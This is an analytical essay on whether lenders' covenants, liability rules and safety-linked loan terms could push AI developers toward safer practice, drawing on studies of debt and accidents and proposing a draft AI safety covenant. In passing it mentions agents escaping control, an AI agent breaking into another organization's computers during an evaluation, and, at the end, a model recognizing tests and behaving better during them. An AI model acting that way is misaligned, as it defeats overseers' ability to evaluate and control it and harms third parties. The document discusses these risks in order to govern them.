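Smaller harms may be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A speed limit for forklifts prevents collisions but not refinery explosions, and an AI developer could similarly reduce everyday errors while neglecting the chance that an agent escapes its control. In a working paper that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, Nie and Zhao found more deaths in Chinese coal mines at companies with more debt. Deaths are closer to the catastrophic harm at issue here, but they still happened often enough for researchers to count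 them.

Counts of AI incidents also share a problem with counts of airline incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a higher share of their incidents, so a safer airline can have a worse record. A lender comparing OpenAI, which has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, to a developer that has published none could easily misjudge which is safer.

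## What changes when lenders gain control or become liable for harm

A company in debt can cut its safety spending without any lender asking it to, so studies of debt and accidents don't reveal much about what lenders want. Economists have learned more from sudden changes in a lender's position, which occur when a borrower breaks a covenant and the lender gains power over it, or when the law makes lenders pay for harm that borrowers cause.

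### How a broken covenant gives lenders power

In September 2005 Digital Generation Systems had more debt than its loan agreement allowed. Its lenders could have demanded repayment, but they waived the breach in return for concessions. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) describes the amended contract, which cut the company's credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved its limit on capital spending and tightened limits on dividends. The company was not close to bankruptcy, and it generated plenty of cash the following year.

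A covenant breach gives lenders the same rights as a missed payment, though they mostly use these rights as a threat. Breaches are common. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) report that 10% to 20% of US public companies were in breach of a financial covenant each year from 1996 to 2008. The typical company in breach that had an S&P rating was rated BB, the rating that investment managers expect for Anthropic.

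Bank loans usually require the borrower to meet financial limits every quarter, while bonds usually apply such limits only when the borrower takes specific actions, such as issuing more debt. Holders of hyperscaler bonds therefore rarely get the chance to bargain as Digital Generation's lenders did.

### What lenders ask for

Companies that break covenants are often in trouble, and might have cut investment even if their lenders had done nothing. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) separates the effect of lenders from the effect of the trouble itself by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant limit. If a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company worth $1.05 billion is in much the same condition as one worth $0.95 billion, but only the second has given its lender the right to intervene.

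Chava and Roberts found that a breach reduced a company's investment by about 1% of its capital per quarter, or 13% of what it had been investing. Investment fell by 2.3% of capital at companies with a single lender, compared with 0.3% at those that borrowed from a large group. Lenders told the researchers that they sometimes responded to a breach by steering companies away from growth projects and toward more reliable short-term income.

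Lenders also influence who runs the company. Nini and colleagues found that the chance of a company forcing out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% before a breach to about 4% in the quarter after it. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after breaches, and that most of the new directors had links to lenders.

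These interventions often helped shareholders too. Nini and colleagues found that after a breach, cash flow improved and the shares earned about five percentage points a year more than comparable investments.

### Safer loans and more injuries

Lenders seem to reduce some risks. In *Operating Risk and the Rights of Lenders to Control It*, Karolyi and Sedunov studied 11 industries, including airlines, mining and oil. They found that a breach of loan terms lowered the probability of operating problems within a year by as much as 10%. They measured how unpredictable a company's operations were, but not how many people the company hurt.

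Workers seem to have fared worse after their employers breached debt covenants. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) used the same kind of comparison as Chava and Roberts for 2,049 companies from 2000 to 2017. In the year after a breach, the number of accidents rose by 22% and safety penalties by 83%. The rise in accidents appeared only at companies with no credit rating or very high debt, and was smaller where unions were strong.

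The accident count comes from the US workplace safety agency's enforcement records, and inspectors sometimes act on workers' complaints. If layoffs made workers more willing to complain, part of the increase could reflect better detection. But layoffs could also cause real injuries by leaving fewer people to do the same work. Chatterjee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that companies cut about 10% of their jobs in the year after a breach. If a company had 22% more accidents and 10% fewer workers, its accidents per worker would be about 36% higher.

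Lenders appear to cut both costs and risk, but the risk they cut is mainly to their own money. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a lender who doesn't understand a company's operations can demand lower overall spending and let managers choose the cuts, which may well fall on safety.

Borrowers may respond differently to breaching a covenant about harm than to breaching a financial one. Lui (2021), in *Essays on Accounting and Environmental Covenants in US Private Lending Agreements*, found that companies increased their capital spending after breaching an environmental covenant, whereas they usually reduce it after breaching a financial covenant. Lenders did not charge them more or tighten their financial covenants. Companies that broke environmental law but had no environmental covenant did not increase their spending. This suggests that the covenant contributed to the increase, although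 companies that accept one may differ in other ways.

### Do companies gamble when they near bankruptcy?

The theory of risk-shifting predicts that a company close to bankruptcy will take bigger risks. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, tested this on oil and gas companies. Exploring new ground is riskier than drilling near wells that already produce, so an oil company's choice of projects shows how much risk it wants to take.

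Gilje found that companies took less investment risk as they approached distress, the opposite of what the theory predicts. To check whether debt was the cause, he used a natural experiment in which companies' debt burdens changed for reasons outside their control. In a 2015 draft, he reports that the reduction was most common among companies with bank debt or debt due soon, but also occurred at those with tight covenants. Lenders seem to prevent gambles even when the contract doesn't mention them, because the borrower will soon need the lenders' consent or money.

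But pressure to renew a loan can also make a company hurry. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) studied projects at 69 oil and gas companies. Heavily indebted companies finished projects early, especially just before renegotiating their loans, even though this made the projects less profitable in the long run. The researchers attribute this to finished wells being better collateral than planned ones.

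An AI developer about to refinance might similarly shorten a model's tests so that it could show the lender some revenue from the model in time, even if the lender hadn't asked for shorter tests.

### When lenders could take control at an AI developer

Under loans like SpaceX's and CoreWeave's, lenders would usually gain control because of poor financial results rather than dangerous conduct. A slump in demand could therefore give them as much power as an accident could.

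The threat of early repayment also works only on a company that has borrowed. If OpenAI's bank credit line were still undrawn, the banks could cancel it after a breach, but they would have no debt to call in.

Lenders would have more influence over a developer with large debts. If they behaved like the lenders in Chava and Roberts's study, they would probably ask it to buy fewer chips and earn more from its existing models. Buying fewer chips could delay the next model, but a general demand to cut costs could also shrink the teams that test models and monitor agents.

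These predictions are uncertain because the companies studied were much smaller. The median loan in Chava and Roberts's samples was $20 million to $25 million, about a thousandth the size of SpaceX's bridge loan. Groups of banks made the SpaceX and CoreWeave loans, and large groups intervened least in the research. Replacing the chief executive would also be harder at Anthropic because of the co-founders' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board.

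Default insurance may further weaken lenders' incentive to intervene. Companies normally invest less after breaching a loan covenant, but Chakraborty, Chava and Ganduri, in *Credit Default Swaps and Lender Incentives in Bank Debt Renegotiations*, found no such fall at companies with default insurance traded on their debt. A bank that has insured its loan loses less if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to spend time changing the borrower's plans. Traders already sell this insurance on Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt.

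Lenders also need to understand the business they are trying to change. *Creditor control rights and resource allocation within firms*, by Ersahin, Irani and Le, found that the cuts after breaches were concentrated where lenders knew the borrower's industry. Karolyi and Sedunov likewise found that lenders with management experience had more effect. Banks that finance AI know about leases, power contracts and customers' credit, but they would have to hire specialists to judge a developer's safety tests. An ordinary lender would gain little from hiring them unless harm to outsiders also cost the lender money.

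### Superfund and the lender with "capacity to influence"

US law on polluted land once put lenders in that position. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters and owners clean up contaminated sites. A company can be liable even if it broke no rules, and it may have to pay for the whole cleanup even if it contributed only a little of the waste. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021), a study of how the law affected lenders and their borrowers, puts the average cost of a cleanup in 1995 at $25 million to $30 million.

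The law exempted lenders who held a property only as collateral and did not participate in managing it, but it didn't define participation. In 1985 a Pennsylvania court held that a lender was exempt as long as it stayed out of day-to-day operations. But in 1990 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could be liable if its role in the borrower's finances gave it the capacity to influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if it never did so.

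Covenants and inspections are among the main ways a lender gains influence, so the ruling discouraged the supervision that might have prevented pollution. Bankers and lawyers also expected less lending. *Managing Lender Liability* (Leas and Hannaman, 2025) quotes a warning that banks would become more reluctant to help struggling borrowers and that old industrial land would stay abandoned.

The EPA tried to narrow lenders' liability with a rule in 1992, but a court struck it down because only courts could decide who was liable. Congress settled the question in 1996 with amendments described in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee, 1996). Under the amendments, a lender becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would, but not merely because it could influence the borrower. It can safely write environmental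 covenants, inspect the site and require the borrower to deal with a leak.

### Why making lenders pay can cause more accidents

The economist Rohan Pitchford argued in 1995 that making lenders fully liable for borrowers' accidents could make accidents more likely. In his model, as Bellon explains it, lenders compete for business and can't write a contract that specifies the borrower's precautions, and an accident bankrupts the borrower. A liable lender recovers its expected costs by asking for a larger repayment. The borrower makes that repayment only if it avoids an accident, so it has less to gain from avoiding one.

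Suppose a developer borrows 40 for a project that will be worth 100 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. An accident would also cause 300 of harm to outsiders. The owners can spend 4.4 of their own money on precautions that lower the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%. The lender can't see whether they do, and competition keeps its average profit at zero.

| | Lender pays no damages | Lender pays 100 | Lender pays all 300 |
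|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment the lender asks for | 40.8 | 42.9 | 77.8 |
| What the owners keep if there is no accident | 59.2 | 57.1 | 22.2 |
| Do the owners pay for precautions? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chance of an accident | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The precautions cost the owners 4.4 and make them eight percentage points more likely to keep what is left after repayment. Without lender liability, the precautions are worth 8% of the 59.2 left after repayment, or 4.7, which is more than they cost. A fully liable lender that expected the owners to take precautions would ask for 46.9. That would leave the owners 53.1, so the precautions would be worth only 4.2 to them. The owners would skip the precautions, so the lender has to ask for 77.8 to cover the higher risk.

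In this example, victims get compensation when the lender is fully liable, but their expected harm rises from 6 to 30. Partial liability avoids this increase because the owners would still pay for precautions as long as the lender owed less than about 205. In 1997 Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont argued for partial liability when a bank can't observe how careful its borrower is.

The result changes if the lender can check whether the developer takes precautions. A fully liable lender could then demand 46.9 from a developer that does and 77.8 from one that doesn't. The owners would average 47.6 with precautions and 20 without, so they would take the precautions.

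Liability is most useful when precautions are worthwhile for society but cost investors more than they save them. Suppose precautions cost 10 and the lender can observe them. If the lender isn't liable, the precautions save investors only 8 on average, so observation alone doesn't get the owners to take them. The owners' average payoff is 48 with precautions and 50 without. If the lender is fully liable, their average payoff is 42 with precautions and 20 without, so they pay for the precautions.

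Other economists questioned Pitchford's assumption that lenders compete. Anthony Heyes, Steven Shavell and Dieter Balkenborg showed that lender liability can lead borrowers to take more care if the lender has strong bargaining power. Such a lender earns more than it needs to stay in business, so it can offer a lower repayment when no accident happens, which gives the borrower more to lose. edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* describes research that reached a similar conclusion, that low lender liability may be best where banks compete hard and high liability where they don't. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to face a lender with that much bargaining power.

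Later work, including some by Pitchford, looked at accidents that are too small to bankrupt the borrower. A lender could punish the borrower for these and so encourage the care that prevents disasters. This works only if the borrower can't hide small accidents and if the same effort prevents both small and large ones. Both conditions might fail for AI developers, since outsiders may never hear of an incident and preventing everyday errors may not prevent a catastrophe.

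### What happened when the law changed

Bellon used the 1996 statute to test these predictions. The Fleet Factors ruling had bound courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so the statute reduced lenders' liability more there than elsewhere. If Pitchford was right, factories in those states should have become cleaner after 1996 compared with factories in the rest of the country.

The companies' on-site pollution rose by 13.7%, and they became 17.54% more likely to violate an environmental rule. Pollution-preventing changes to production methods fell by 36.64%. The drop was smaller in the 2026 version of the study, where investment in pollution-reducing technology fell by 14.7%, perhaps because Bellon used a different measure.

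Several details suggest that lenders' behavior explains the increase in pollution. Pollution that the Superfund law doesn't cover, such as smokestack emissions, did not change. Production didn't rise either, so factories weren't polluting more just because they were busier. The effects were larger for companies with high debt or a high risk of bankruptcy, and for the most toxic chemicals, which posed the greatest risk to a liable lender. Relaxing the liability also had some benefit, since employment rose by about 2%.

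The 1996 statute also made it legally safer for lenders to supervise their borrowers. If fear of liability had been the main obstacle to supervision, pollution should have fallen. Instead, lenders appear to have used their influence less, because their lower risk of liability gave them less reason to use it.

The 2008 Apex Oil court ruling provides a test in the other direction. Before it, a bankrupt company could often escape an order to clean up old pollution, which left more money for its lenders. The ruling required companies to obey certain cleanup orders even after bankruptcy, which cost Apex about $150 million. In *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found that heavy polluters close to bankruptcy paid more to borrow and received lower bond ratings after the ruling. These companies also did more to prevent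 pollution and released less of the chemicals that the ruling covered, but not less of other chemicals.

The Apex ruling put cleanup ahead of repaying lenders, who could lose up to the full amount of their loans. Superfund exposed lenders to larger losses, because a lender that became liable could owe far more than it had lent.

### Would liable lenders monitor AI developers, charge more or leave?

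Lenders in these studies mostly charged riskier borrowers more and also got them to be more careful. They can also learn from one borrower's trouble. *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending* (Dai, Landsman and Peng, 2024) found that after the EPA took enforcement action against one company, other companies with the same lender reduced their pollution. If the same pattern held for AI, a severe penalty against OpenAI could lead a bank that lends to both OpenAI and Anthropic to ask Anthropic harder questions.

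Factories are easier to monitor than AI developers, though. An inspector can test the soil, and US factories have to report their toxic releases to the government every year. A bank has no comparable measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. The developer in the numerical example took expensive precautions because the lender could observe them. If banks can't judge an AI developer's precautions, Pitchford's result becomes a concern.

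The size of the possible harm also makes lenders more likely to withdraw. Suppose a developer has fully drawn a $15 billion credit line and has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. If the banks were liable for all of it, their expected cost would be $5 billion a year, and they would have to add about 33 percentage points to the interest rate. Any developer with a choice would sell shares instead. If the law capped the banks' liability at $15 billion, the extra charge would be about one percentage point. The developer might accept that, but the banks could still owe $15 billion in damages on top of losing their loan.

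Unlimited liability could also make many lenders judgment-proof themselves, because they couldn't pay the full damages. And if banks withdrew, less regulated lenders might replace them. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2021) found that after governments moved to put a price on carbon emissions, banks gave high-emission companies shorter and more expensive loans, and those companies got more of their loans from lenders outside the banking system. Private credit funds already lend heavily to AI projects.

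A rule like the one in the Apex case would fit some AI debt better. If victims had first claim on chips that survived an accident, a lender whose collateral was those chips would have a reason to care about the accident. But the rule would do little where an SPV owns the chips and the developer only rents them, since victims would be suing the developer. Superfund avoids this problem because the owner of a polluted site can be liable for it, but a server that once ran a dangerous model has no contamination for its owner to clean up.

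### Do AI laws reach lenders?

Under the three AI safety laws that could affect SpaceX's loan, lending to an AI company does not by itself give a lender any duties, such as testing models or reporting incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers, and the EU AI Act regulates companies that provide, import, distribute or use AI models and systems. But a bank that took over a developer after a default and kept training models might have to comply as a developer itself.

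These laws can still reach lenders indirectly, through the borrower's finances, but only if the penalties are large enough. Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance* shows in a model that loan contracts add to public enforcement only once that enforcement is strong enough, and that this threshold rises with the size of the harm. SB 53's fines are tiny compared with the damage a catastrophic accident could do.

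## Proposals to write safety terms into loans

Even if fines are too small to make lenders care about a developer's safety, lenders could ask for safety promises in the loan agreement. Lawyers have begun to suggest such terms, and the terms of some loans already depend on how much a borrower pollutes or how many of its workers get hurt.

### What lawyers advise

The law firm Goulston & Storrs gave some of the most specific advice in National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026). It suggested that lenders to companies that depend on AI consider asking for:

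- a statement that the borrower knows of no misuse of its models;
- reports of material model failures, regulators' inquiries, serious data incidents and AI lawsuits;
- a covenant to maintain reasonable AI governance, including internal controls and policies for managing risk.

The firm presents governance covenants partly as an early warning of problems that could disrupt the borrower's business or damage its reputation. The suggested wording is also loose enough that a developer that rarely looks for misuse can truthfully say it knows of none. A developer that tests each model for two days could argue that its governance is reasonable.

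Other advice concerns repayment more directly. Sidley's *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025) recommends financial covenants that allow for AI companies' unsteady revenue and hard-to-value assets. Bloomberg Law's *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) suggests covenants on intellectual property, because copyright owners are suing over training data. Katten's *AI in Private Credit* tells lenders to consider whether their usual checks cover a borrower's AI-related operational and regulatory risks.

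Some signed loans mention AI. LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025) announced a list of publicly filed agreements with AI provisions, including general AI covenants, but did not name the borrowers. SpaceX's bridge loan and the unredacted terms of CoreWeave's May 2026 loan contain no AI governance covenant. Goulston & Storrs doubts that AI terms will become standard soon.

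### Interest rates that move with a target

In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate falls if the borrower meets an environmental or social target and often rises if the borrower misses it. The borrower can spend the money on anything. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Lending*, counted 1,831 of these loans from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. One, to the building-equipment maker Johnson Controls, had targets for employee safety as well as greenhouse gas emissions.

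The rate adjustments are small, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Responsible Capital* puts the typical adjustment at a few hundredths of a percentage point. The interest rate on a 2019 loan to the can maker Crown Holdings changed by 0.025 points for each step in a sustainability rating. By comparison, a one-step cut in HP's credit rating would have raised the rate on its 2020 credit line by 0.125 points.

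AMD, which makes AI chips, had a loan of this kind. Under its *Credit Agreement* (2022), the interest rate on a $3 billion credit line could move by up to 0.05 percentage points depending on the company's greenhouse gas emissions, or up to $1.5 million a year if AMD borrowed the full amount. The fee on unused credit could also move by 0.01 percentage points.

AMD reported its own results in a yearly certificate, and Wells Fargo, which administered the loan, had no duty to check them. If a mistake made the interest too low, AMD had to pay the difference, but the mistake wasn't a default as long as AMD followed the correction procedure. If AMD sent no certificate, it paid the maximum increase, so it could not avoid the penalty by not reporting. The same rule would be useful in a safety covenant.

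In May 2026 AMD replaced this credit line with a $5 billion one that has no financial covenants, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026). The new agreement's table of contents has no section on sustainability adjustments, and the interest margin depends only on AMD's credit rating. AMD doesn't explain the change in the filing.

### Did these loans change what borrowers did?

Kim and colleagues found that borrowers' environmental and social scores did not improve after they took out sustainability-linked loans. About 37% of the loans had no publicly disclosed, measurable target, and the scores of borrowers with these loans got worse. Borrowers that disclosed their targets started with good scores and kept them.

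Companies also paid up to 0.18 percentage points more for these loans than for similar ordinary ones, mainly in fees. That is several times the usual discount for meeting a target, so the label probably mattered more than the discount to many borrowers. Of three other studies that Kim and colleagues cite, one found that conduct improved among European borrowers and two found no improvement.

*Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2026) found that banks gave these loans disproportionately to companies with stronger credit, which largely explains the borrowers' lower default rates. Similarly, if careful AI developers were the first to accept safety-linked loans, the borrowers could have fewer accidents even if the loan terms had no effect.

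Restricting what a borrower does with the money may work better than adjusting the loan's price. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) compared sustainability-linked loans with green loans, which can pay only for environmental projects. Companies' carbon emissions fell substantially in the second and third years after green loans but did not change significantly after sustainability-linked loans. But the study included only 30 green loans, and the companies that took them may have planned to cut emissions anyway.

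### Promises about pollution

Environmental covenants require specific conduct from the borrower instead of adjusting the interest rate. The accounting researcher Shushu Jiang, who studied them with Stacey Choy, Scott Liao and Emma Wang, describes three types. Disclosure covenants require the borrower to tell lenders about environmental problems, action covenants to prevent or repair damage, and audit covenants to hire outside professionals to check.

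In their sample, 42% of loans had at least one environmental covenant, and about half of those had only disclosure covenants. Borrowers with environmental covenants cut toxic releases more in states where regulators inspected factories and punished violations more often. In those states, disclosure covenants worked better when combined with action or audit covenants. Lenders there had more to lose from a polluting borrower, and regulators' findings helped them notice broken covenants.

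Lenders seem to use environmental covenants mainly to protect their own money. Dai, Macciocchi and Morris found in *Pollution, Specialization, and Uncertainty* that the use of these covenants was related only to pollution of land and water at the borrower's own sites. Factory smoke can hurt the neighbors without reducing the factory's value as collateral. An AI model could similarly cause great harm without damaging the chips that secure the loan.

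*Environmental Covenants and Lenders' Economic Incentives*, a later set of slides by the same researchers, explains when lenders need a special covenant. If nobody makes the polluter pay, lenders may not care. If regulators make it pay promptly, ordinary interest rates and collateral are enough. Covenants are most useful when the bill is large but arrives years later, because the borrower can save money now and leave a debt that must be repaid before the lender's loan. The slides list environmental liabilities of $60 million to more than $5 billion at individual companies. Lenders to AI developers have no such record from which to estimate what an unsafe developer might cost them.

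The evidence on regulation is mixed. The slides also cite a study by Demerjian and colleagues that found fewer environmental covenants where regulators had made stronger commitments, which suggests that lenders sometimes rely on the government instead of setting their own environmental terms.

### The Equator Principles

In 2003, after a campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, Citi and other banks introduced the Equator Principles, voluntary rules for financing large projects such as dams and mines. Banks that adopt them must assess a project's environmental and social risks, and the rules include independent review, covenants and monitoring. By January 2023, 138 financial institutions in 38 countries had adopted them.

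In *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues studied four large US banks that adopted the principles between 2003 and 2006. They looked at the banks' ordinary corporate loans because the banks had extended similar checks to them. After adoption, a bank's loans were about 19 percentage points more likely to contain an environmental covenant than other banks' loans. Loans with these covenants were also more likely to be renegotiated or end early, which the researchers interpret as enforcement.

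Borrowers' scores for reducing emissions rose by about 8 points out of 100. These scores are ratings rather than measured emissions, and cleaner companies may have preferred these banks. The borrowers also paid an estimated 0.45 percentage points less interest, or 0.20 less when the researchers compared each borrower with itself. So a strict covenant may be worth accepting if it persuades a lender that the company is less risky.

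The principles also made it harder for a borrower to avoid environmental terms by changing banks. The four banks, Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan, handled 69% of the loans in the database from 2001 to 2007. All four helped arrange AMD's 2026 credit line, directly or through subsidiaries.

### A draft AI safety covenant

An AI safety covenant could require audits, disclosure and action, as the stronger environmental covenants do. The draft below is for a $15 billion credit line to a frontier AI developer.

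| Part | What the developer promises | Who verifies it | What counts as a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | An independent evaluator will test each new frontier model before customers can use it | An evaluator from a list agreed at signing, who reports to the lenders and the developer at the same time | Releasing a model that is untested or has failed a test | No new draws until the developer withdraws the model or the evaluator confirms a fix |
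| Notice | The developer will report a serious incident to lenders within 72 hours of learning of it, and to regulators as the law requires | An outside auditor, who checks the developer's incident records every quarter | Reporting late, hiding an incident or refusing the audit | No new draws until the developer files the report and the auditor completes a check |
| Correction | The developer will fix the cause of a serious incident before it borrows more | The evaluator, who must decide within 30 days of receiving evidence of the fix | Requesting money with a false statement that the problem is fixed | Lenders refuse the draw; a deliberate falsehood is an event of default |

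A serious incident would include a death or serious injury, the theft of a model's weights, or an AI agent's unauthorized entry into another organization's computers. It would count whether or not it threatened repayment, which avoids the main weakness of SpaceX's notice clause, which applies only to events that could have a material adverse effect.

Suppose the developer has borrowed $5 billion and the evaluator finds that a new model can help people carry out a dangerous attack. The developer can still borrow the remaining $10 billion, but not if it releases the model before solving the problem. Failing a test is not itself a breach, because penalizing failure would give the developer a reason to look for an easier test.

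The draft would affect testing, model delays and incident reporting. It would affect the containment of agents mostly after an incident, and it would not require a pause in development. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to its lenders and fix the cause before borrowing more.

### Choosing a penalty that lenders would use

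An interest adjustment like AMD's would be far too small. On a fully drawn $15 billion, 0.05 percentage points is $7.5 million a year, about Anthropic's hourly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If delaying a model cost Anthropic 1% of one quarter's revenue, about $170 million, the interest rate would have to change by about 1.1 percentage points for a year to match that loss.

Larger interest rate adjustments are possible. Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic already adds 4 percentage points to the rate on notes issued during a breach, which is 80 times AMD's maximum adjustment. But a chip supplier has little reason to count a skipped safety test as a breach.

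Demanding full repayment when a developer breaches a safety term may be too severe. It could bankrupt a financially weak developer and lose the lenders money, so the developer might reasonably expect them to waive the breach.

Lenders can stop new draws more easily because they only have to keep their money. If the developer had to pay 2 percentage points more in interest to replace the unused $10 billion, the stop would cost it $200 million a year. But a developer with plenty of cash would lose almost nothing. AMD had borrowed nothing on its new credit line when it signed the agreement, and OpenAI had drawn nothing from its bank line when it last reported on it.

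A developer could also borrow the full amount just before releasing an unsafe model. Lenders could prevent this by providing the money in stages, as CoreWeave's lenders did. Those lenders already set conditions for each draw, and they could also require an evaluator to confirm that the customer had kept its testing promises.

The confirmation would have to come before the SPV ordered the chips. Otherwise, a decision by its customer could leave the SPV with servers it couldn't pay for. The customer contract would also have to require the developer to cooperate with the evaluator, since the developer doesn't sign the loan.

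### If the developer refuses

*Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026), from the loan industry's trade association, LSTA, described the market for large bank loans as still "broadly borrower-friendly" in the second quarter of 2026. A strong developer could refuse a safety clause, and a bank hoping for other business from the company might agree to drop it.

Developers would find it harder to refuse safety terms if banks adopted a common clause, as they did with the Equator Principles. A developer would then gain less by switching banks, and each bank would worry less about losing business to a more lenient competitor. But the clause would not bind bond investors, private credit funds or buyers of shares, and the least careful developers would have the most reason to turn to them. The clause would also be voluntary, so banks could later drop it.

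A public safety standard would save each bank from writing its own tests. The covenant could require a developer to follow the safety framework that California's SB 53 already makes it publish. Lenders could then act on a violation even if it was too small to threaten repayment, which they can't do under SpaceX's compliance clause. But the developer writes its own framework, so the loan would have to prevent it from weakening the framework just before a release. For example, the loan could hold the developer to the version in force at signing unless the evaluator approved a change.

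Lenders would still need a reason to ask for these terms, so a public standard with serious penalties would probably do more than a model clause alone.

### A reason not to look

A duty to report incidents could discourage a developer from finding them. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year. One monitors its agents closely and finds eight, while the other finds two. If each reported incident stopped a developer from drawing more of its loan, the careful one would be blocked much more often.

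The draft reduces this problem by allowing draws to resume once the developer has fixed the cause. Lenders could reduce it further by letting draws continue for 30 days after a prompt report, but stopping them at once if an auditor finds an incident the developer missed or hid. They could also require a minimum level of monitoring, such as complete records of what agents do on outside websites. The auditor could then examine a random sample of those records instead of relying on the developer's list of incidents.

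An evaluator that depends on developers for work may hesitate to fail a model, much as a rating agency may hesitate to downgrade a client. The lenders could choose the evaluator from an agreed list and have the developer pay the fee before testing begins. That would make the evaluator more independent, but it wouldn't make the tests more accurate. If a model can recognize a test and behave better during it, an honest evaluator could still approve a dangerous release.
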